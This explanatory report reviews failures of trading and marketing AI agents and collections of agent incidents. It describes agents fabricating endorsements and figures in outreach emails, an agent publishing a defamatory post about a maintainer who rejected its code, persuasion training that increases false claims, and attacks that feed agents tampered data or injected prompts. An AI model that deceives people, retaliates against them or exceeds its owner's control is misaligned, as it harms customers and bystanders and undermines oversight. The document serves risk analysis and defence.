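The rule applies to brokers and dealers that have access to an exchange or a similar trading system, or that give customers access, but not to the customers or the companies that made the agent and the model. An agent's orders still have to pass the broker's checks, which the model's output can't switch off.

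But the financial limits exist mainly to protect the broker and the market. In the lost-confirmation example, the customer has $100,000 and the agent spends $12,000, so the broker has no credit risk to justify refusing the orders. Only the check for duplicates would help, but each broker decides how strict to make it, and a customer may have good reasons to buy $2,000 of the same share twice in a morning. An owner who wants no more than 2% in any company has to enforce that limit separately.

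### Lobstar Wilde

An agent that controls its own cryptocurrency wallet may have no broker to check what it sends. In February 2026 Nik Pash gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet holding $50,000, a Twitter account and access to trading tools. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) describes Pash as an OpenAI employee. He tells the story under the name pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*.

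Strangers created a crypto token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money online. Then one tool call had a name longer than the provider's 200-character limit, and the provider rejected every further request in that conversation, so Pash had to start a new one. The agent reread its old messages and resumed its habits, but its saved notes had no record of the 52 million tokens.

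A stranger asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $320 in cryptocurrency. The agent bought about $300 of its token and checked its balance only afterwards. It mistook the full balance of 52 million tokens for the amount it had just bought and sent all of it to the stranger.

Reports disagree about how much that was worth:

| Source | Reported value |
| --- | --- |
| Pash, first-hand | roughly $450,000 |
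| Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026), citing blockchain data | $441,788 for about 52.4 million tokens |
| ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site | about $250,000 |

The number of tokens is well supported, but the dollar values are only that number multiplied by the market price, and nobody could have sold 5% of a days-old token's supply without pushing the price down. The recipient sold part of the gift for about $40,000, according to Whale Alert. Pash didn't lose the original stake, since trading fees from the token kept going into the wallet, which later held over $300,000.

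The cause is also in dispute. Whale Alert reports that observers suspected a misplaced decimal or an interface error, while according to the OECD's AI-generated summary, the agent misinterpreted the request. Pash, the agent's owner, gives a first-hand and far more detailed explanation, which is probably right but uncorroborated. If it is right, comparing the balance before and after the purchase would have exposed the mistake. A limit on the size of each transfer would have exposed it too, because the agent sent about 1,400 times what the stranger had asked for.

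### TradeTrap: interfering with one link at a time

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) deliberately tested the kind of failure seen in the Lobstar Wilde case. They divided a trading agent into four components: market intelligence, strategy formulation, portfolio and ledger handling, and trade execution. They tampered with one thing at a time while the agent, starting with $5,000, traded about 100 large US stocks, including technology stocks, at recorded prices from October 2025. They attacked the first three components. For execution, they list risks such as delays and misused tools but report no comparable test.

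They used two kinds of agent. In the "adaptive" kind, the model chooses its own tools and steps, while the "procedural" kind always follows the same sequence of analysis, decision and order. The table gives the return over the month without and with each attack:

| Attack | Adaptive agent | Procedural agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake news stories, with real prices | 11.59% → 5.26% | 5.83% with the attack |
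| Instructions that reverse the meaning of market signals | 7.81% → 0.89% | 0.91% → 0.57% |
| Invented trades added to the saved record | 7.81% → 1.88% | 0.99% → −0.17% |
| False reports of current holdings | 7.81% → 9.83% | 0.91% → −61.02% |

The last attack most resembles the lost confirmation. The adaptive agent always saw a holding of zero in one stock, so it kept buying. It made money because the price happened to rise, which is a good reason not to judge a trading agent by its profits alone. The procedural agent always saw a holding it didn't have and kept selling it, which built up a *short position*, a bet on a falling price in which the trader sells borrowed shares. The market rose, and the agent had lost most of the $5,000 by the end of the month.

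In another test, the researchers fed the adaptive agent false prices that showed Apple and Microsoft shares falling by about 60% in a day. The agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks, then sold everything the next day when the reported prices recovered. The day after that, it wrongly treated nine Apple shares as still in its portfolio and made no trades.

These results apply only partly to real markets. Replaying old prices is reasonable for a $5,000 account, because such small orders would hardly move a large company's share price. But the tests left out fees and the gap between the expected price and the price paid. This overstates the returns of the agent with reversed instructions, which made 391 trades instead of 47. The smaller differences may also be due to chance, since a drop from 0.91% to 0.57% is $17 on this account. Yan and colleagues call the procedural agent's 5.83% return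 under fake news close to its normal result, but its normal runs in the other tests returned less than 1%, so that comparison is not very informative.

A real broker would probably have stepped in before the loss reached 61%, because the agent's positions averaged over six times its capital. The mechanism should carry over to real trading better than the amounts, because any agent that sees the wrong holdings and tries to correct them will keep trading.

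### Fifteen published designs

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, examined 15 trading agents from academic papers to see what would limit such losses. None of the seven that come with code enforces a position limit or a *stop-loss* (an order to sell once the price falls to a set level) outside the model. QuantAgent's paper describes a stop-loss, but its code does not include one.

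None of the seven can send an order to a broker either. They are research programs that print decisions or replay old prices, so whoever connects one to a brokerage account has to write the ordering code and could add limits then. The lack of hard limits still matters because people who copy these programs inherit it. The most popular, TradingAgents, has over 100,000 stars on GitHub. It takes more than four minutes to reach a decision, so an emergency stop that waits for the model would be too slow.

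Wang and Saxena then tested how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash react to bad news. Each model started with 300 shares and had to buy, sell or hold. When the researchers added one unsourced headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares.

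All three also sold every time after reading the fake press release that cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. Luna did better on two other famous hoaxes. It held in 318 of 324 decisions and usually wrote that the news needed confirmation. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases after a 2013 hoax tweet about an attack on Barack Obama. When the researchers replaced his name with "the President", it sold in 96%, so it had probably recognised the old hoax in the first test rather than judged the claim.

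The models in the test had no way to check a story. A multi-tool agent could search for a second report, though it might find only copies of the first.

### When many agents sell at once

One investor who sells on a fake headline loses some money but barely moves the market. The danger to the market comes from many agents doing the same thing within minutes. Wang and Saxena simulated this with up to 800 agents that traded the way the three models had.

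The simulation covers one hour of trading in a single stock worth $100. Each agent holds 300 shares and decides every four minutes. When the price is below $100, *value traders* buy 80 shares a second for every dollar of the gap. A fall of 5% or more counts as a flash crash.

Four hundred agents together hold 120,000 shares. If a single seller spreads that many over ten minutes, the market must absorb 200 shares a second, which requires a gap of $2.50, and the simulated price does fall by 2.6%. If all the agents sell within one four-minute cycle, the rate rises to 500 shares a second and the gap to $6.25. The simulated price fell further, by about 9.6%, because the simulation also makes each sale move the price more when trading is volatile. The headline caused a flash crash in every run with 400 agents.

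Wang and Saxena also tried the ten-minute sale and a crash the size of the one in 2010, when US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour. The table shows the average deepest fall, with 400 agents trading as DeepSeek did:

| Set-up | Fake headline | Ten-minute sale | 2010-sized crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
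| Agents need a second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Agents have a position cap and stop trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| A sharp fall freezes agents' orders for ten minutes, without asking the model | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Stop-losses made the simulated shocks far worse. When each agent automatically sold after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales triggered the next. A stop-loss is a sensible precaution for one account but can be dangerous when hundreds of accounts hold the same stock with the same trigger. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend that an agent stop trading and keep its shares when it reaches its loss limit.

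The simulation is good evidence for how agents selling together could cause a crash and which controls might help. It can't show how likely a crash is, because the stock's underlying value is fixed except in one separate test, the value traders never panic, and the researchers chose how much selling the market could absorb. They checked one weak point by having Luna decide live for every agent after the headline. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents, the same as in the ordinary simulation.

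### Why agents might not herd

Real agents don't all run on the same schedule. When Wang and Saxena let each agent follow its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs. Owners also give their agents different instructions. With five types of investor, from day traders to people who rarely sell, 200 agents caused a crash in 4% of runs instead of about 90%. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders prevented all crashes with 200 agents. Models also differ, as Luna's sceptical responses to two of the hoaxes show.

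None of these changes removed the danger once there were enough agents. On separate clocks, 600 agents still crashed the market in 97% of runs, and 400 agents did so every time with five investor types or with split orders. Mixing the three models made almost no difference when agents saw the fake headline, because all three usually sold. Different models may also be less independent than they look. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. In practice, agents could also end up on the same clock if thousands of customers use a feature like Robinhood's planned Loops to trade at the same time every morning.

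The amount of money involved is a stronger reason for doubt. It took 1,500 agents to make a crash nearly certain in a stock five times as deep as the simulated one, and Wang and Saxena compare that number to about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. But each simulated agent has $30,000 in one stock, while the average Robinhood agent account holds under $2,000 in total. The 1,500 agents would therefore have to sell $45 million of shares, about 18% of the $250 million in all of Robinhood's agent accounts.

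Even the $12 million held by 400 agents is about 5% of that total. That large a share is unlikely to be in one thinly traded stock today, unless the stock becomes a craze among people who use agents. Robinhood's customers also have to approve each trade by default, which would spread out the selling. Herding by these accounts is therefore unlikely to crash a large stock now, but that could change quickly if the money in them grows tenfold or large funds start to trade the same way.

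### What regulators have said

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokerage firms under the SEC. Its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (December 2025) lists risks of AI agents, including agents that act without human approval, exceed their user's authority, or take so many steps that nobody can trace how they reached a result. At the time, FINRA's member firms mostly used generative AI to summarise documents. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reports that some were also looking at agents that devise trading strategies and place orders, with varying amounts of human oversight.

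In June 2026, according to Wang and Saxena, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about herding and correlated trades by AI agents at registered brokers.

The Bank of England has been the most outspoken about risks to the wider market. On 30 June 2026, its deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that trading agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison, and that they may need new rules (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee added that agents might collude or make it harder to find a buyer or seller (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee's assessment that month covered agents at different institutions responding to similar information (Business Quarter,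 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

These are warnings about what could happen. Now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026) reports that the Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out whether agents herd. They are also considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market.

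US exchanges pause trading in a large stock when its price moves too far from its average over the previous five minutes. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, that pause didn't start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline. The agents' sales were spread over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

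## Marketing: agents that publish, contact people and spend on advertising

A trading agent's mistakes mostly cost its owner money, but a marketing agent's mistakes can also harm people who never agreed to deal with it, such as a customer who buys a shoe because of a false claim or a stranger who has to answer its emails.

A marketing agent researches, drafts, publishes or sends, and advertises, then uses the resulting figures to adjust the text, audience or budget for the next round. Suppose the agent promoting the running shoe reads on a fan forum that the shoe is waterproof, which it isn't. It puts the claim on the product page and in one of two advertisements. The next morning, the "waterproof" advertisement has more clicks, so the agent moves money to it and uses the claim everywhere.

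A coding agent that makes a mistake may see a failing test, but a marketing agent mostly sees clicks, opens and replies. These measure attention, and a false claim can raise all of them. Publication is also hard to reverse. The owner can delete a page in seconds, but can't recall a delivered email or reach everyone who read the claim.

### What the advertising platforms allow

On 29 April 2026, Meta let outside assistants, including Claude and ChatGPT, connect to advertisers' accounts. PPC Land (2026) describes this as the first time Meta had opened its advertising system to other companies' AI at that level. Agents could create and edit whole campaigns, and PPC Land reports that a command-line tool released the same day could also delete them. In July, *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026) announced that any developer with a Meta app could build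 on the same connection.

Amazon Ads lets agents create, update and delete campaigns, change account-level settings and see billing data. Google describes its own connector as a way for agents to retrieve and analyse campaign data, and One PPC Agency's *Google Ads MCP Server* reports that Google's documentation calls the current release read-only. An agent that misreads a figure therefore can't raise a budget through that connector. But if the agent can also run commands and its credential permits changes, it may be able to bypass the connector and contact Google's advertising system directly.

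There is much less public evidence about what agents do with this access in marketing than in coding or trading. Researchers have collected hundreds of coding failures, and several owners of the affected systems have written detailed accounts. There seems to be no comparable account of an agent wasting a named company's advertising budget. One reason may be that a deleted database stops a business at once, while a misleading advertisement may increase its sales. The best evidence comes from simulations, one experiment that sent real emails, and an incident in a software project.

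### Raising the budget on a misread figure

Suppose the agent runs two advertisements at $1 a click, and each pair of shoes earns $40 before advertising costs:

| | Advertisement A | Advertisement B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Views | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Clicks, and their cost | 400 ($400) | 200 ($200) |
| Pairs sold | 4 | 10 |
| Profit after advertising | −$240 | $200 |

An agent that judges by clicks will move the budget to A and lose more money every day. Nothing looks wrong, because the click figures are accurate and the platform accepts the budget change.

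Small samples can mislead an agent too. If two advertisements each have a 2% chance of a click per view, their totals after 1,000 views each will differ by six clicks or more nearly 40% of the time. An agent that moves money between them every morning will often be reacting to chance.

An agent may read the figures correctly and still not act on them. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 both identified that their advertising was losing money. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped two campaigns and cut the third to $2 a day. The third campaign then made $151.82 after advertising costs, a return of 8.93. GLM-5.2 didn't consistently reduce its budgets.

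If the return is profit divided by spending, GPT-5.6 Sol's success came from about $17 of advertising. A $1,700 campaign probably wouldn't earn the same return, because it would have to reach people who are less interested. *AD-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on advertising analytics, evaluates the steps an agent takes as well as its final answer. Checking the steps helps to find misread figures, but an owner still needs a spending cap in case the agent reads the figures correctly and keeps spending.

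### Three hundred emails

The closest real case to an unsupervised marketing campaign comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents with their own computers and internet access pursue open-ended goals. *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky) describes agents working to reduce global poverty and to create a popular daily puzzle game. For the poverty goal, an agent built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. Over two weeks, four Claude models from 2025 tried to send about 300 emails promoting the tool and the game to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained false statements.

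The worst of these began with a rejection. Heifer International, a charity, was the only organisation that answered about the benefits tool, and it declined twice. The false claim then grew:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the charity had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and told the other agents that this counted as "social proof".
2. In later emails it wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable and had tested how fast it loaded. Another agent had done that test.
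3. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool.
4. Claude Opus 4.1, which had received one of the rejections itself and understood it, eventually described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

The host included Opus's notes in every prompt, and those notes contained both the rejection and the claim of social proof. The agent therefore had the information it needed to catch the error.

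Most of the agents sending the puzzle emails were accurate at first but began inventing things after five to ten emails, including testimonials from teachers and player numbers. No colleague had sent them a misleading message. Tekofsky found no statement in the models' reasoning that they intended to lie. One model's stated reason for the invented player numbers was "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance".

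Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful emails. GPT-5 also sent seven, some with made-up endorsements. These samples are too small to rank the models, especially since the Claude models' claims became less truthful as they sent more emails.

The damage was limited because the agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. A more capable agent that looked up the right addresses would have sent the same falsehoods to several times as many people. Invented addresses are also risky because one may belong to a stranger. Even accurate messages can go to the wrong people if the agent selects the wrong customer list, and a retry loop can send the same message repeatedly.

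AI Village has since told its agents not to send unsolicited email. An owner can enforce such a rule by having the host send email only to recipients on an approved list. False claims are harder to block, but the host could hold any message that names another organisation until a person has checked the evidence for its claims.

Better checking by the agent doesn't prevent deception that its owner wants. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes how a policy group's lawyer received questions from a reporter who apparently didn't exist. The news site had published nearly 100 articles with real quotes gathered this way. The finding relied partly on an AI detection tool, which can be wrong.

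### Training a model to win customers

The AI Village agents had no training for the job. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether rewarding a model for winning customers makes it more deceptive. For the sales test, they had a small model write two pitches for each of 1,024 electronic products, working from product descriptions. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, commented on the pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitches most customers preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments.

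The trained models wrote pitches for 1,024 other products, and GPT-4o compared each pitch with the product description and flagged misrepresentation. In one example, the untrained model didn't mention what a watch case was made of, while the model trained on comments said it was silicone, although the description didn't say so.

| Model and training | Gain in share of customers' choices | Pitches with misrepresentation, before → after | Number out of 1,024 |
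| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 0.08 points | 0.91% → 1.43% | 9 → 15 |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 0.52 points | 0.91% → 1.27% | 9 → 13 |
| Llama, preferred pitches | 6.26 points | 2.28% → 2.41% | 23 → 25 |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 5.93 points | 2.28% → 2.60% | 23 → 27 |

El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. The version that gained 6.3 points had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. An increase in "sales" here means winning more head-to-head comparisons, not selling more goods.

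The sales result is weak evidence. Misrepresentation rose in all four versions, but by only two to six pitches in a thousand, which could be chance. Qwen's pitches also became less accurate while winning almost no extra customers, so its results show little sign of a trade-off between accuracy and sales.

The changes were larger in the other two tests. When El and Zou trained models to win votes, disinformation in campaign statements rose by 22 to 27% in all four versions. When they used comments to train Qwen to win engagement on social media, the share of its posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same training, so competition doesn't always make a model less truthful.

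OpenAI's systems rejected El and Zou's attempt to train an OpenAI model on election content. El and Zou found no comparable block on training for sales or social media engagement.

### Are simulated customers too easy to persuade?

El and Zou tested this objection for one model. They showed people pairs of descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained on comments, and asked which made them more likely to buy. People chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated result. So training also made the descriptions more persuasive to real people, but the test didn't measure whether false claims caused the gain.

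El and Zou also used a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. With this audience, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average, and election disinformation didn't change.

In both the simulation and the human test, people had to prefer one of two pitches. Real customers can ignore both, but simulated customers are bad at doing so. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in payment. At several points in a conversation, Chen had a model write the customer's next message based on the exchange so far, then compared it with the customer's actual message.

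The simulation was accurate for people who eventually bought. Among those who didn't, real customers showed resistance in 25.1% of messages and simulated ones in 13.5%. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. Telling the model that it could lose interest made the simulated customers less eager on average, but mostly by making the eventual buyers too reluctant.

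A company that trains or tests a sales agent on simulated customers may therefore overestimate how well pressure works. Chen studied only conversations from one service in one country, not advertisements, but the bias probably affects any simulation in which the customer can't leave.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues found a much larger rise in false claims. They trained two small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials. Each model had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince a simulated juror, and its reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief in a conviction rose. When that belief started at 10%, the smaller model's invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Both models also invented more claims when they had to persuade someone to view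 a house, a task they had not been trained on.

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Instructions listing the forbidden tactics helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued.
- Training the model to recognise invented claims made it almost perfect at doing so, yet it used about as many forbidden tactics as before.
- Deducting reward for each forbidden tactic, along with the instructions, cut their use by more than half. It worked better against pressure than against false claims, and the model became less persuasive than it would have been without the deduction.

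The best results came from also training the model on honest examples first. But the same model both played the juror and judged the tactics, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that judge overlooks. The second remedy's failure matters for marketing because it suggests that asking an agent whether its claims are true won't reliably stop it from making false ones.

Most companies don't train their own models, but an agent that tests many advertisements can favour false claims without any training. If 2.28% of drafts contain a misrepresentation, the rate for the untrained Llama, a batch of 20 drafts has a 37% chance of including at least one. If that draft attracts more clicks than the honest ones, the agent will keep it and discard them.

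A check for false statements would also miss much of the slant. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models told to persuade shoppers used glowing language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for others. They added warnings and caveats to unsponsored books much more often than to sponsored ones. Fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books.

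### Pursuing a goal with whatever tool is at hand

Codex reportedly opened 48 pull requests (proposed code changes) after a user asked it to promote a video. The report has too little detail to establish why it did so or who received them. A coding agent may have no social media account, but it can open pull requests, and each one puts text in front of the people who run a project. An agent can therefore use pull requests to send unsolicited advertising.

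A much better documented case from February 2026 followed the same chain of researching, drafting and publishing, though it was not a marketing task. An agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project requires a human who understands each change.

Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then researched his past contributions and looked for personal information about him online. It published a post on its own blog that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. Willison (2026) notes that it also linked to the post under the closed proposal, where other contributors would see it.

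The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* includes part of the operator's statement. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported comments on its proposals, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the hit piece or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six more days.

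The agent's sandbox protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish to the internet. Requiring a person to approve any post about a named individual would have protected him much better.

It isn't certain that the agent acted alone. Shambaugh found that it was active day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. This is good evidence of automation, but it doesn't rule out a single instruction from a person. The operator's denial is anonymous and can't be checked. 404 Media calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and points out that people had posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

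The agent apologised, but the false information kept spreading. The technology site Ars Technica published an article about the dispute that attributed made-up, AI-generated quotes to Shambaugh, then withdrew it. Some readers took the withdrawal to mean that the attack itself hadn't happened.

### Who answers for what an agent publishes

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. El and Zou argue that an invented product claim, like the one about silicone, could reasonably count as a violation. The Commission doesn't have to prove intent to deceive, so a business can't escape liability by blaming its agent's wording. The Commission also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it, which comes close to a legal duty for an agent's owner to check the agent's claims.

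The CAN-SPAM Act allows unsolicited commercial email but bans misleading subject lines and false sender details. Each message must include a postal address and a way to opt out, and the business must honour opt-out requests within ten working days. A company that pays someone else to send its advertising can still be responsible for it. If a message already breaks the law, using software to guess addresses makes the violation more serious. The AI Village emails came close to this kind of violation, though messages to charities about a free tool may not count as commercial.

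European rules are stricter about the first message. Under the ePrivacy Directive, a business generally needs a person's consent before sending them marketing email, with an exception for marketing similar products to existing customers. Member states have more freedom to set their own rules for email to companies. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading claims to consumers by a trader or anyone acting on the trader's behalf. A shoe company and the marketing agency that runs its agent could therefore both be liable for misleading claims the agent makes.

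These rules apply whether a person or a program wrote the text, so the business that uses the agent is the obvious one to hold responsible. It is less clear when the company that made the model would share responsibility. Enforcement also requires finding the sender. An advertising account is normally linked to a customer and a payment method, but a blog or an email address may not reveal who runs it. Shambaugh could not trace MJ Rathbun's operator, who came forward voluntarily but remained anonymous.

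## How often these failures occur

A single case shows that an agent can delete a database or run up a huge bill, but not how often that happens. Calculating a frequency requires both a count of incidents and a count of runs. Several groups have published incident counts, but almost nobody publishes the number of runs.

### What counts as an incident

In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out a user's data without the user clicking on anything in it. They called the attack EchoLeak, and there is no documented case of a customer losing data through it. A month later, Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database. Lists of agent incidents include both events, but only the deletion is *realised harm*, meaning that a real person or organisation suffered a consequence. EchoLeak is a *demonstrated weakness*, because researchers showed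 only that the harm was possible.

The count also depends on whether it includes failures that involved no attacker and failures that began in tests. The break-in at Hugging Face began in a test, and no attacker directed the agents, but it affected a real company. A list limited to attacks would leave it out, and so would a list limited to ordinary use.

### Four collections

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record must have a source that the team could open and a quotation that supports it. The registry covers actions by agents, including some physical robots, as well as attacks on AI systems and cases where people acted on a model's output. An attack campaign gets one record however many victims it had.

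Only 184 of the 487 records (38%) involve realised harm, and how an event became public largely determines which ones do:

| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| An agent or robot failed with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Researchers reported a weakness to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated an attack | 86 | 3 |

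The 38% therefore mostly reflects how much security researchers publish. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involved realised harm. Leaving out records from one prolific research website raises that share to 31%. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading any of these shares as the risk of using agents. They disclose a conflict of interest, as their employer sells agent-security products.

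The ROGUE-AI catalogue in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) is narrower. It includes an incident only if an agent used a tool to do something that was harmful or gave an attacker what they wanted. The team found 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026 and had AI agents compare each with the most detailed source available. This check led to corrections in 76 reports, usually to a number, date or model name, and found two that the sources contradicted. In one case, a headline said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

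After further exclusions, 199 incidents remained, 67 of them from coding agents. Researchers demonstrated 89 of the 199 on commercial products, 28 came from developers' evaluations, and 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports. The other 72 caused harm in live use, most often data loss (32 cases), followed by data disclosure and agents breaking out of containment (10 each).

The two collections give very different answers about how often an attacker is involved:

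| Incidents counted | Without an attacker | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Incident Registry, all records | 92 of 487 | 19% |
| Agent Incident Registry, realised harm | 87 of 184 | 47% |
| ROGUE-AI, all incidents | 90 of 199 | 45% |
| ROGUE-AI, harm in live use | 62 of 72 | 86% |

The last row is the most relevant to what has gone wrong for users, because it leaves out demonstrations and includes only cases where the agent's own action caused the harm. The full lists are more useful for seeing what researchers can make agents do. Language models assigned ROGUE-AI's labels, and when another model relabelled the 72 cases, it agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 of them. The 86% could be off by several points, but cases with attackers would still be a small minority.

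METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has only 44 entries because METR includes a case only if the agent deliberately acted against its user's intention. The deletion of Matt Shumer's files would not qualify if a mistaken variable caused it, as OpenAI's explanation suggests. METR took 18 incidents from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, nearly all of them Anthropic's reports on its own models, and companies shared the other two anonymously. A developer that publishes more about its models' misbehaviour will therefore contribute more entries. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gave the total as 44 after the July break-in, so the list can't show how quickly incidents are increasing either.

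The fourth collection comes from Cyera, which sells data-security products. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, started with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026. They used Claude to clean and group the reports, reviewed the results by hand, and kept 344 that were relevant to businesses. They write that in 188 of these, an AI system caused harm in a company's live systems with no attacker involved.

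Cyera's categories are less reliable than its general finding. The three main ones add up to 218 incidents, not 188, and Cyera doesn't say whether it counted some incidents twice. The article's text gives 19 cases of financial harm and 65 of deletion, while its chart gives 10 and 69. The article also counts robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers, and it discusses a Sears chatbot whose customer records were in a publicly accessible database. The Sears case looks more like badly configured storage than an agent's action. Cyera has a commercial reason to make the problem look large, but ROGUE-AI, which comes from a university team, also found that most harm in live use involved no attacker.

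Adding the four totals would count some incidents more than once, because they come from collections that draw on many of the same public reports. The Replit deletion, for example, appears in at least two of the collections.

### Which of the four failures appear

None of the collections uses the categories of excessive compute use, infinite loops, unauthorised data access and unvalidated code. The closest matches are:

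| Failure | Closest categories | Representation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excessive compute use | Part of Cyera's 10 or 19 cases of financial harm | Poor |
| Infinite loops | Part of the same cases, part of Cyera's service disruptions, and perhaps ROGUE-AI's 2 cases in which recovery from an error grew into the harm | Poor |
| Unauthorised data access | 44 demonstrated prompt injections that disclosed data and 10 disclosures in live use (ROGUE-AI); 22 exposures (Cyera) | Good for weaknesses, moderate for realised harm |
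| Unvalidated code | 32 cases of data loss in live use (ROGUE-AI); 65 or 69 deletions (Cyera) | Good for deletions, poor for other damage |

The last match is only approximate, because none of these categories shows whether anyone checked the code before it ran. The studies of 547 coding failures and of file damage, described under unvalidated code, have the same limitation. Some of the deletions came from correct commands run on the wrong target.

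So little has been written about loops and overspending that a few doubtful stories could make up much of the evidence. Halamish and Tokarev write that hard limits would turn "a $47,000 incident into a $200 one", apparently referring to the poorly supported story of the market-research agents.

### Do costs, trades and marketing errors go unreported?

Coding failures are probably reported publicly more often than overspends or trading losses. A developer who loses files often complains on the coding tool's public GitHub page, where researchers can find the report. An overspend appears on a private bill, which the owner may pay quietly or persuade the provider to reduce. A trading loss can look like an ordinary bad bet. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their collection almost certainly undercounts failures that leave no trace.

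Some of the financial failures on record were reported because the user was a programmer. In one of Cyera's examples, a user asked Claude Code to close a single cryptocurrency position. The agent moved about 1,446 USDT (a token worth roughly one dollar) from the user's ordinary wallet to their futures trading wallet. The user reported it on the coding tool's GitHub page. A customer of a retail trading app has no comparable public place to report a fault, and might never learn that the agent caused it.

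Company filings don't show how often these failures occur either. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to the SEC. When a company's filings didn't mention the relevant risk, the researchers couldn't tell whether the incident had cost nothing or the company had left the cost out. The study also didn't cover many AI developers because they were private companies.

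A short list of incidents can also mean that few people use agents for that work. Payments and trading account for 10 of ROGUE-AI's 199 incidents, or 5%. Finance made up no more than a few percent of tool calls in Anthropic's classification, so 5% isn't obviously too low. Coding accounts for 34% of the incidents and nearly half of the tool calls. This crude comparison suggests that coding agents dominate the catalogue because they are heavily used rather than unusually dangerous. However, tool calls are a poor measure of how much work agents do, and four of the ten payment and trading incidents were prompt injections, which mostly come from researchers' own demonstrations.

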